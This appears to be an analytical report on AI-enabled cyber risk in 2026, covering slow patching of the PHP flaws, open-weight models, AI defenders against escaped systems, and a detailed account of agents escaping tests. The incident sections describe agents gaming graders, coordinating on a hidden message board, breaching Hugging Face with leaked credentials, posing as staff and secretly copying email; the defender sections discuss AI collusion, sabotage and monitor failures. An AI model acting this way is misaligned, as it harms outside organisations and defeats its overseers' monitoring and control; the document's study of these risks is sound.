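Defenders' head start was shorter than the time they need to clear the backlog of flaws. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released that month, was about as good at cyber tasks as a closed model from February. AISI also found a smaller gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, at first only for selected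 security partners. Z.ai's own tests put it ahead of the leading American models at finding known flaws but behind two of them at exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai later released the weights.

Defenders therefore had better tools than the public for about five months. In the 42-day example, that would have been plenty of time. But the example assumes that someone starts work on every flaw as soon as AI finds it, and most of Anthropic's findings were still waiting.

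### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Researchers used AI to find two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. Either flaw could let an outsider take control of a web server. The PHP developers released fixes on 21 October 2026, but Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempt to exploit the flaws came four days earlier.

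Keeping the flaws secret had proved difficult. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dan Lorenc, whose company distributes secure versions of open-source software. One of the original researchers told Lorenc's team only that something was coming in PHP. That same night, the team found the flaw by giving a leading AI model a very general instruction. If a hint is enough to find a flaw, the usual practice of warning many companies privately before a release becomes much riskier.

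After the PHP developers released a fix, other suppliers also had to prepare their own updates, because many servers get PHP through a Linux distribution, a software package or a ready-made system image. GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026) listed one Red Hat version that still had no fix a day after the release.

*PHP2Shell* (Shriki, Dorfman and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of exposed machines fell by 67% within about a week among organisations that the cloud-security company Wiz monitors. About 52% of the affected organisations still had at least one exposed machine. Repair was slower across the wider internet, where Censys scans found 11.2 million PHP services running a repaired version and 32.5 million running a vulnerable one, as Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reported. About 4.3 million services were upgraded on each of the two days after the release, and then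 the pace dropped sharply. On 30 October, 29.6 million were still vulnerable, according to Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026).

The Censys figures probably exaggerate the danger, since some suppliers fix the flaw without changing the version number that Censys reads. More than half of all PHP services reveal no version. But about 24 million services run versions that the developers no longer maintain. The developers released source code patches for three of those versions, which administrators have to build in themselves, and nothing for the rest. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* calculated that only about 8.8 million of the vulnerable services could be fixed by simply upgrading to a finished release.

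By Censys's numbers, about a quarter of services had been repaired after nearly a week, which corresponds to the worst column in the table of usable flaws. No catastrophe followed, although sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses by 26 October. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that nobody had shown a reliable attack that worked everywhere. The best-documented success was a campaign that took control of 24 firewalls in four countries. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* explains that attackers have to adapt the exploit to each target, so an exploit that works on one server rarely works on the next.

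The episode is evidence that a serious flaw does not automatically bring down the internet, even when people are slow to install the fix. It is weaker evidence about the next flaw, which might be easier to exploit at scale.

### Open-weight models and the limits on criminals

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are among the best-known critics of the idea that AI will transform society abruptly. In September 2026 they published an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, whose second part is about cyber risk. They think it plausible that better agents will upset the balance between attackers and defenders. They aren't certain, but consider the evidence strong enough to call for urgent action. They also admit they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

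They doubt the worst predictions about open-weight models because most cybercriminals use surprisingly simple methods. They think the difficulty of turning a break-in into money is what holds criminals back. A ransomware gang has to find a victim who can pay, negotiate, collect the payment and hide it from the police. A model that is better at breaking in helps little with those steps. Saxe offers some support for this, writing that AI that can help deceive people has been widely available for several years and attackers have not completely changed how they operate.

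This is a good reason to expect crime to grow more slowly than hacking ability, but it offers less protection against the runaway scenario. An agent that breaks into a company to improve its test score doesn't need to make money from the break-in, and neither does a government that wants to cause damage. An escaped AI that had to rent servers would face some of the same difficulties as a criminal, but one that stole computing power could avoid most of them.

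Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish two ways of making an AI company's own agents safer: "alignment", which changes the model, and "control", which puts external limits on what it can do. Neither helps against somebody who wants to cause harm with an open-weight model. For those cases, Narayanan and Kapoor want defences in the systems that attackers target.

The early experience with GLM-5.3 has not settled the matter. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been released openly in April. He revisited this claim on 30 October, after the PHP flaws and several other serious incidents, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and he no longer thought "fine" was the right word for the expensive period of adjustment he expects.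 GLM-5.3 had been public for at most a couple of months by then, so criminals and states had had little time to build on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare what may be coming to the Morris worm, a program that a 23-year-old student released on 2 November 1988. He wanted to measure the size of the network, but a bug made the program overwhelm the computers it reached. According to Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), it infected about 6,000 machines within hours, roughly 10% of the internet at the time. The worm had no criminal business behind it, so the difficulty of making money did not limit its spread.

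The worm also frightened governments and companies into preparing for deliberate attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise think it helps that the agents of 2026 came to light while they were still far from causing serious harm. But a tenth of the internet today would include hospitals, banks and power companies, whereas in 1988 it was a network of researchers. In GovAI's *Report Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, experts' median estimate of the probability of at least one attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that AI able to build such worms was widely available. Expected annual damage rose to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and GovAI stresses the high uncertainty.

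### Diversity and shared software

Events in October supported Vishal Misra's argument that diversity protects the internet. Attackers couldn't use one exploit against all PHP servers, mainly because the servers differ in their versions, settings and surrounding software. Misra also told CBS News that the internet "was built to survive the loss of any part of it", whether the attacker is a person or a model.

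AI weakens this protection by making it faster to adapt an attack. Hacktron found that leading models could adapt the PHP exploit to a new target in hours. The open models it tested couldn't do it, but Hacktron expects that gap to narrow. If an expert needs a week for each new configuration, a thousand configurations would take one person about 20 years. If an AI agent needs five hours for each, 100 agents working at once could finish in about two days. Diversity would still stop some attacks and require more computing power from the attacker, but it would delay a well-equipped swarm of agents by days where it might have stopped a human team altogether.

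Diversity forces attackers to adapt their exploit, but it also slows defenders, because suppliers must prepare many versions of a repair and owners must work out which one they need. By 28 October, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre was tracking 757 products that might contain the PHP flaws and was still investigating 354 of them. An owner may have a vulnerable firewall without knowing that it contains PHP.

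That number also shows how much supposedly different products have in common. Two companies can buy firewalls from rival manufacturers and still depend on the same PHP code. Misra is right about the routers that carry internet traffic, but the services people rely on are much more concentrated. In 2024 a faulty update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices.

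The update was not an attack, and the company withdrew it within hours. An attacker who controlled a similar supplier could cause similar harm deliberately and would not help with the recovery. So diversity is a strong argument against a takeover of the whole internet, but a weak one against a disaster that starts with a widely used supplier. Concentration does help defenders in one way, because a large supplier can install a repair for all its customers at once. When GitLab disclosed a severe flaw in its software in October, it had already repaired the sites it hosts, but customers who ran their own copies had to upgrade them.

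### Hospitals and water utilities

The organisations whose failure would do the most harm are often the slowest to install repairs. A water plant cannot restart its control system for every new repair, and a hospital may need the manufacturer's approval before it changes the software in a scanner. Both may use equipment that is decades old. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said in IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings* that critical infrastructure is "really, really difficult" to patch, and that it is an open question how much early access will help organisations with fewer resources.

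*The Dual-Use Gap* asks who "us" is in the phrase "Good AI will defend us." If large companies get the best defensive AI first, attackers who adopt AI will find the remaining targets easier by comparison. A hospital with one overworked administrator can't do much with a list of 500 flaws, even an accurate one.

Anthropic has tried to address this by bringing in organisations from power, water and health care, along with the suppliers whose software they use. Working with suppliers is more promising, because one supplier can write a repair for thousands of utilities, but the utilities still have to install it. In October, attackers succeeded against Plex, a media server that people mostly run at home, even though the repair had been available for more than two months.

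AI can also help with software that its developers have abandoned. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, came under attack soon after the PHP flaws became public. Its staff took the site offline, used Claude to write repairs for their old versions of PHP and tested them with simulated attacks by AI models on their own computers. The site was back within a day. Few water utilities have engineers who could do that, or could stop work for a day while they tried. But many could disconnect their control systems from the public internet. They would lose remote access, but disconnecting protects equipment that nobody will ever repair, and utilities can do it before anyone knows what the next flaw is.

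## AI that detects and removes an escaped system

Defenders will never repair every flaw in time, so some AI systems will probably escape, and someone will have to find and remove them. Optimists expect trustworthy AI systems to do most of that work, because those systems would far outnumber any that escaped and have far more resources.

A swarm the size of July's would need about 35 servers to run a large model. By the lower estimate, the world had 750,000 suitable servers in January 2026. If defenders set aside one in a thousand, they would have more than 20 times the swarm's computing power.

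### AI police or armour

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, has made this argument for years. Before a June 2023 debate in Toronto, he told the Canadian outlet The Hub that good people will have the more powerful AI because they are far more numerous and better funded than bad ones. He extended the argument to AI that nobody controls in a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said that many groups would build intelligent systems and some would succeed in making them safe, and he described the response to a rogue system as "my smart AI police against your rogue AI".

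LeCun's argument relies on progress being gradual, with no sudden discovery that puts one system far ahead. Fridman asked about an AI that could convince people of anything. LeCun replied that such an AI would never reach them, because everyone would have an AI assistant at least as smart, which would discard its messages the way an email filter discards spam.

In October 2026, LeCun still had "zero concerns" about rogue AI, but he now emphasised prevention (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed the year's incidents on badly designed test environments and said that many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity. If he is right about that, it weakens the case for relying on those companies to build defensive AI.

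In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI almost unlimited power while everyone else's defences stay about the same. Yet the scenario also has AI curing cancer before 2030. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by then, Buterin argues, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, faster warnings to infected people threefold, and a modest boost to immunity 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold reduction. He doesn't expect people to win such a conflict cleanly, but he thinks a high chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already had a strong position to lose.

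Buterin would rather protect potential targets ("armor the sheep") than hunt escaped systems, partly because a powerful AI could take over a central force built to do the hunting. Protection also works on a machine even if nobody knows where the escaped system is. For this approach to work, he says, the leading AI must not control all the local authorities that run physical security, be able to hack every defence at once, or have talked people out of defending themselves. To help people resist such persuasion, he wants everyone to have an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them.

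Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, answered on the forum LessWrong in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He agreed that armour is better where it is feasible, but pointed out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't put everyone in body armour. A replicator on cheap TV boxes would pose the same problem, because most owners will never secure those devices and somebody would have to hunt the AI down.

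Whether defenders use AI to hunt the escaped system or to protect against it, their AI has to be about as capable as that system, trustworthy, already in place, allowed to act, and fast enough.

### How far behind a defender can be

Buterin himself thinks defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. He told 80,000 Hours that a small lead could become a large one if the rate of growth itself keeps rising, whereas the ratios of power between AIs stay the same if they all improve exponentially. The worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that increases compute a hundredfold, because whoever makes it could find the remaining improvements before anyone else.

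A six-month lead matters more when AI improves faster. If the efficiency of AI software doubles every six months, the leader's software stays twice as efficient as its follower's, but if it doubles every month, the leader's is 64 times as efficient. METR found in October that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a defender six months behind Anthropic would be missing about as much progress as one a year behind would have missed before.

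Kokotajlo thinks six months is probably too far behind. The stronger AI might find a strategy the defenders had missed, or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects making AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than that. Tom Davidson of Forethought replied that six months seems fine, because a takeover and the physical infrastructure it needs would take years to roll out. That is a good answer for the last step of the runaway scenario, when an AI needs robots and factories, but it doesn't help much against a botnet. In Palisade's laboratory, a model spread across machines in four countries in under three hours.

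In 2026, the gap depended on who was defending. Anyone could normally download a model as good as the best closed ones within four to eight months. Organisations in Project Glasswing had access to Mythos Preview while the public still had to wait. AI companies also had models that no outside defender could use. METR's review of Anthropic covered three unreleased models, and OpenAI withheld its latest model over safety concerns.

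Some of the most likely escapes involve unreleased models, because companies test models for dangerous abilities before release. Sabin notes that the July agents escaped during a hacking test of this kind, with their safety classifiers switched off. An organisation attacked by an escaped model may therefore be facing one that it can't yet buy.

The developer of an escaped model still has the model and could use other copies to find and remove the ones that escaped, but those copies might share whatever fault caused the escape. An older model, or one from a rival company, is more likely to behave differently but may also be weaker. Defenders can probably get by with a somewhat weaker AI on their own networks, where they know which programs should be running and can disconnect any machine, but they don't have these advantages on machines that nobody looks after.

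### Whether anyone can build a trustworthy defender

*Munk AI debate*, a commentary on the Toronto event by AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, raises a more basic objection to LeCun's argument. Byrnes argues that people cannot use powerful good AI to stop bad AI if nobody knows how to build the good AI. LeCun believes he knows how, at least in outline, but Byrnes thinks LeCun's design would produce human-level AI that pursues its own interests "with callous disregard for humanity". He considers this probably the main reason they disagree. If Byrnes is right, outnumbering a rogue AI with defensive AIs would not help, because the defensive AIs would be unreliable too.

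LeCun's opinion of language models makes the problem worse. He told Griffiths that they are "intrinsically unsafe" and predicted that better systems would replace them within five years. The systems he has in mind would choose their actions by optimising an explicit objective, with limits such as obeying humans written into them. In 2023 he said that nobody had built one yet, so he didn't know whether the design worked. Claude and the other models that defenders were using in 2026 are language models, so LeCun's reasoning requires the new systems to arrive before defenders need them.

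LeCun could answer that language models are also too limited to be very dangerous, since he thinks they lack essential components of human-level intelligence. That may be true of a takeover, but it is less reassuring about a botnet, which requires hacking skill more than general intelligence, and language models already have a lot of hacking skill.

The more a defensive AI is able to do, the more its operators need to be able to trust it. An unreliable AI that reads one company's network records and alerts a person can do limited harm, though it may fail to raise an alert when one is needed. An AI that can delete programs on millions of machines could itself cause a disaster, which is largely why RAND's Vermeer considered a hunter/killer AI risky.

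Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, suggested that people's ability to test whether an AI is trustworthy may matter more than their ability to build one that is. Untrustworthy systems would have to keep people from discovering a working test. Lifland thinks superintelligent AI could probably do this, but the need to do it might seriously constrain systems only somewhat better than humans.

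### In place, allowed to act and fast enough

Byrnes compares AI safety to fire safety. Fires rarely spread through whole cities because cities pay for fire brigades and enforce building codes, but an outsider might conclude that fires are not much of a problem. The prediction that good AI will stop bad AI likewise depends on somebody building the defences beforehand.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, doubts that they will. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, he asked why nobody had built an AI in advance to talk people out of delusions brought on by chatbots. This is only one example, and companies have a stronger financial reason to keep out hackers than to prevent delusions. Buterin concedes that many of his countermeasures might be unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world. His only examples of the loyal personal AI were scattered pilots, such as a Taiwanese app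 that checks messages on the user's phone.

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to sketch his own version of the scenario in a few pages, ending around 2035. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to say who builds the protective AI, because in AI 2027 nobody has the technical ability until 2028, when the leading AI might already be undermining them. Both men acknowledge that this objection is weaker if progress is slower than in AI 2027. In 2026 the best-known defensive programmes mostly use AI to find software flaws. An organisation that has used AI to repair its software doesn't necessarily have an AI watching for intruders.

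An AI defender can monitor its owner's machines and disconnect them, and a model's provider can cut off a customer. To act on anyone else's machines, a defender generally needs a court order or the owner's consent, because breaking into somebody else's computer is a crime in most countries, even to clean it. Governments can authorise wider operations, as the American, German and Canadian authorities did against four botnets in March 2026. Removing a swarm spread over a dozen countries would require authorisation in each.

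False alarms are a good reason not to let a detection AI shut down servers automatically. Suppose an AI checks a million servers every day, finds all 35 that are running a swarm, and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest. It would raise about 1,035 alarms a day, of which 3% would be real, and few owners would let it act on its own with that record. If a person spent half an hour on each alarm, about 65 people could check them all in a working day, which cloud companies could easily afford. But the same error rate across a billion household devices would produce a million false alarms a day.

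The speed required depends on how fast the escaped system spreads. If its copies double in number every *d* days, defenders have to remove at least

1 − 2^(−1/d)

of them each day to stop the total from growing. If the copies double every three days, which is the kind of pace Anthropic's researchers imagined for household devices, that is 21% a day. It rises to 50% if they double daily and 94% if they double every six hours. Defenders who removed 30% a day against the three-day replicator would reduce a thousand copies to about one in eight weeks, provided they could reach every infected device. If they could never reach a tenth of the devices, the replicator could survive there and spread again.

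Detection was poor in July, when OpenAI's lagged three days behind Hugging Face's disclosure. A system that doubled every six hours would grow about 4,000-fold in that time. AI that reads network records continuously should be much better at noticing an attack, but it is less clear that it would shorten the time people need to decide what to do. In a talk published as *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Paul Christiano says he expects AI systems to take over most monitoring, and even law enforcement, because decisions will have to be quick. That would solve the problem of speed by giving the defenders' AI much more power, so wrongly trusting it would do far more harm.

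### Ten defenders with the same fault

Suppose ten AI systems monitor the same network, each misses an intruder 20% of the time, and one alarm is enough to catch it. If their failures are independent, all ten miss the intruder in 0.2^10 of cases, or about one in ten million. If they share the same fault, they all miss the same intruders, and the combined miss rate stays at 20%. Between these extremes, the miss rate depends on how many really different kinds of defender there are.

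| Ten defenders | Chance that all of them miss the intruder |
|---|---|
| All fail independently | 1 in 10 million |
| Five pairs, each pair sharing a fault | 1 in 3,000 |
| Two groups of five, each group sharing a fault | 1 in 25 |
| All share one fault | 1 in 5 |

If a shared fault blinds all ten systems in even 1% of cases, they all fail about 100,000 times as often as they would if they were independent. Adding 90 more systems with the same fault would not help. Buterin's 18-fold reduction in disease has the same weakness, because multiplying the three effects is valid only if one attack doesn't disable several of them together.

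The calculation changes when each defender guards its own network and the aim is to remove every copy. If ten defenders each fail 20% of the time independently, at least one fails in 89% of cases, compared with 20% if they all share a single fault. Using different kinds of defender makes it much more likely that at least one raises the alarm, but also more likely that a copy survives somewhere after the first attempt. Surviving copies matter less if the defenders that succeeded can share what to look for with the others.

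Different models may well share faults. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, argued in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post that even hundreds of leading companies would train their models with similar methods and data. He added that a model can already start to act like another after training on its output. Defenders also tend to buy the best models from the same few companies. For a botnet in the near future, a shared blind spot is probably a bigger problem than deliberate betrayal.

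### When AI systems side with each other

The argument from numbers assumes that most AI systems are on people's side. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AI systems with only human-like abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated against people.

Christiano accepts LeCun's argument for a single system, because in a world full of AI, other systems would oppose one that behaved badly or alert people to it. He worries about what happens once AI systems could succeed by acting together, which he compares to a coup. Suppose 100 AI systems would all like to take over, an attempt by fewer than 60 would fail, and people delete any system that takes part in a failed attempt. A system does best to stay loyal and report any rebels if it expects the others to stay loyal, but it does better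 to join a rebellion if it expects 60 others to rebel.

AI defenders might stop dozens of isolated escapes and still join an attempt that looked likely to win. Their aims are the same in both cases, so good behaviour now doesn't show what they would do later. Christiano suggests that a war could trigger the switch by making it harder for people to respond. A few early successes might also convince other systems that people were losing control, or the systems might tell one another that the time had come. If 10 rebels were enough instead of 60, a much smaller event would trigger the switch.

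Christiano calls his conclusions speculative and puts their likelihood in the "tens of percent". His scenario also requires AI to be running factories, data centres and most of the monitoring. When he gave the talk, he thought people would probably be fine even if every system built with the same basic techniques turned on them simultaneously. Such collusion is therefore a stronger objection to relying on AI police in the long run than to using them against a botnet now.

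Carl Shulman told Patel that the many safety plans that rely on one AI to police others would fail in his scenario, in which every AI wants a takeover. He gave the example of constitutional AI, in which an AI judges a model's answers against written principles. LeCun would reject the premise, because he thinks a desire to dominate has to be built in, as evolution built it into baboons but not orangutans. But agents can work together against their operator without such a desire. The July agents were pursuing a test score, and CBS News reports that they collaborated through a secret message board. They came from one company, so this is weak evidence about what rival companies' models would do. In the staged study that *Signals in the Noise* cites, models also protected another model from deletion.

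Untrustworthy systems might also betray each other. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, Lukas Finnveden argued that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Another commenter replied that one of three such systems might do better by helping people defeat the other two in return for 80% of all future resources than by joining them for a third. Thane Ruthenis objected that people could neither enforce such a deal nor check that the AI meant to keep it. Finnveden agreed that cooperation between the systems wasn't certain, but doubted that people would credibly offer so much.

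Sabotage could be less visible than a revolt. Demski pointed out that AI would design most of the defensive technology in Buterin's picture, so untrustworthy AI could do the work badly. Davidson suggested that a company ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for 50. If the AI missed an excellent idea that the experts found, that would be some evidence against it. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what such an omission meant. He compared the AI to a company that funds some good causes but neglects the ones that would limit its power, and said such neglect rarely persuades the public that the company is evil. He conceded that the check might work if everyone at the AI company took it seriously, but he expected its leaders to trust the AI by then. The check also works only while human experts can still recognise a good defence.

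Systems that rebel before they are strong enough to win would give defenders some warning. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that some might do so because they fear replacement, are overconfident, or have aims that fall well short of global control. Christiano also thinks small, local failures would be valuable evidence, but he warns that if developers simply train the next model not to do what the last one did, it may learn either to behave or to wait for an attempt too big for people to correct.

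## What the escapes of 2026 show

AI agents escaped from tests several times in 2026, so the objections can now be compared with real events. The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Both companies published accounts of it, and OpenAI let three investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research work at its offices for six days.

### The attack on Hugging Face

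The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to see what its models could do at full strength. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose public version has more safeguards.

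Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. When agents couldn't pass honestly, they looked for ways to cheat, and such shortcuts had sometimes earned a reward during training.

The trouble began weeks before the attack, when agents in training discovered they could leave each other notes in a shared store of software packages.

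| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team sees some of the activity |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have administrator access to the package store, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume on a rebuilt store |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
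| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI gets an alert about agents inside its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events and begins shutting the agents down |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and stops one more version of the research model |

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble three times before the attack, so Singal's statement that the company noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it needs correcting. But the staff didn't recognise the signs as an escape that could hurt another company. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages.

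The rebuild in early July erased those messages but not what the research model had learned. It had trained while agents could exchange notes, and by 8 July its agents had found a new way to do so. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the new message board by 13 July. One agent with an unusually long run ahead of it issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others recruited agents near the end of their runs to try experiments that would probably make them fail their own tests. The investigators think the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have done alone.

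The agents had worked out the expected answers within hours. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had taken a shortcut. They were wrong, and could have got full marks by submitting the answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI's report puts more weight on their search for solutions.

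On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and shared them. After another agent showed a way in, the share of active board members taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within a day. About 700 agents eventually joined. They went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours.

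The attack ended partly by accident. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them unexpectedly, since the agents had not discussed running out of budget at that time. Activity was already much lower when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

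The episode continued inside OpenAI on 19 July, when agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind. They used the keys to regain administrator access to the package store, then took control of a cluster of research machines. Their activity set off the alert that led OpenAI to discover its part in the attack.

The damage was modest for an intrusion this deep. Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, copied four private code repositories and collected many credentials. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the hacking tests. The company found no tampering with public models. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI. He alleges that repairs took Hugging Face's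 security team two weeks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026).

### How much AI helped the defenders

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI was the first to detect the attack, when the language models the company uses to sort through security records flagged a pattern that revealed the intruders. The company then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions and work out what had happened, which took hours instead of the usual days.

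The commercial models Hugging Face first tried for that analysis refused to help, because their safeguards could not distinguish a company investigating real attack commands from a criminal using them. Hugging Face switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. People tend to overlook this advantage of open-weight models when debating their use by criminals. Organisations with fewer resources may not be able to do the same, because Hugging Face had suitable chips and people who knew how to use them, and most hospitals have neither.

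The case is good evidence that AI speeds up detection and investigation, but weaker evidence that AI can defeat an active swarm, because many of the attackers had stopped before the lockout.

OpenAI says its current monitoring, in which AI reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI developed the monitoring with knowledge of this attack. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule may matter as much as the monitoring, because people who received earlier alerts let the test continue.

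The outside investigation faced the problem of shared faults. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These assistants made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators didn't catch the assistants lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

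### The other incidents

The breaches of three outside organisations by Claude models during Anthropic's tests took longer to come to light. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the tests dated back to April and that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July. A malicious software package published by one model had run on 15 systems. At least one incident seems to have gone undisclosed for three months or more, though Anthropic may have known about the breaches earlier.

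The only figure for how often agents take unauthorised action on the live internet comes from the UK AI Security Institute. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that they did so in 10 of the Institute's 122 test runs, or 8%. With so few cases, the true rate for such runs could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. At 8%, a laboratory that started 30 of them would have a 92% chance of at least one unauthorised action. The rate for ordinary work may be far lower, because test designers often choose tasks likely to elicit misbehaviour.

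OpenAI's agents also hacked an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The California complaint alleges access to a foreign government's databases containing health information, possibly in the same incident.

On 20 September, two months after the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent escaped during a training run. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) says that the agent sent a query to an outside chatbot and that OpenAI stopped the run. Five days later, OpenAI announced a wider pause in training and testing its most advanced models. According to Infobae, the attorney general claims that this pause lasted only five days.

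The October case involving Google's Gemini began when a customer, the research company Trajectory Labs, wanted to see what agents would do with an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and told them repeatedly never to stop. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark they had been asked about. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* says that Epoch noticed and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours the agents sent 487 messages and tried more than 200 times to reach private evaluation logs, and some posed as employees. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could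 not confirm this.

| Incident | Where the model ran | Who noticed | Time to notice | What ended it | AI help for defenders | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's machines | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | About 2 days at Hugging Face, 11 at OpenAI | Unexplained stop of many agents, then Hugging Face's lockout and OpenAI's shutdown | Yes, for detection and analysis | Access to five customer datasets, private code and credentials |
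| Anthropic's three breaches, from April | Probably servers Anthropic controls | Anthropic | Unknown, possibly months | Unknown | Unknown | Three organisations breached, malicious package on 15 systems |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | Unknown | The Institute | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unauthorised actions in 10 runs, effects unknown |
| Australian government website | Probably OpenAI's machines | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Site hacked, extent unknown |
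| OpenAI training run, 20 September | OpenAI's machines | Probably OpenAI | Unknown, at most 5 days | OpenAI stopped the run | Unknown | Query to an outside chatbot, no known damage |
| Epoch AI's website, October | Probably Google's machines | Epoch AI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Attempts to reach private data, success unknown |

Only the first row is close to complete, and the public list of incidents is probably incomplete too. In September OpenAI disclosed six more under a new reporting framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). The California complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing and had made only 27 of those cases public. No court has tested these allegations. If the numbers are right, the unpublished cases outnumber the published ones by about two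 to one, and they could be less serious or more serious.

Companies have also begun to report attempts that failed or were not completed. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an OpenAI disclosure of 18 November about an agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the AI company Cohere said in October that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test.

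### Hardware, delay and the off switch

None of the public accounts describes independent hosting. In July the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and used a machine at a cloud provider as a relay, but the model stayed on OpenAI's chips. The agents never had to find hardware with enough memory, pay for it or move a large file of weights past a security team, so the July events did not test Thickstun and Lee's claim that independent hosting is difficult.

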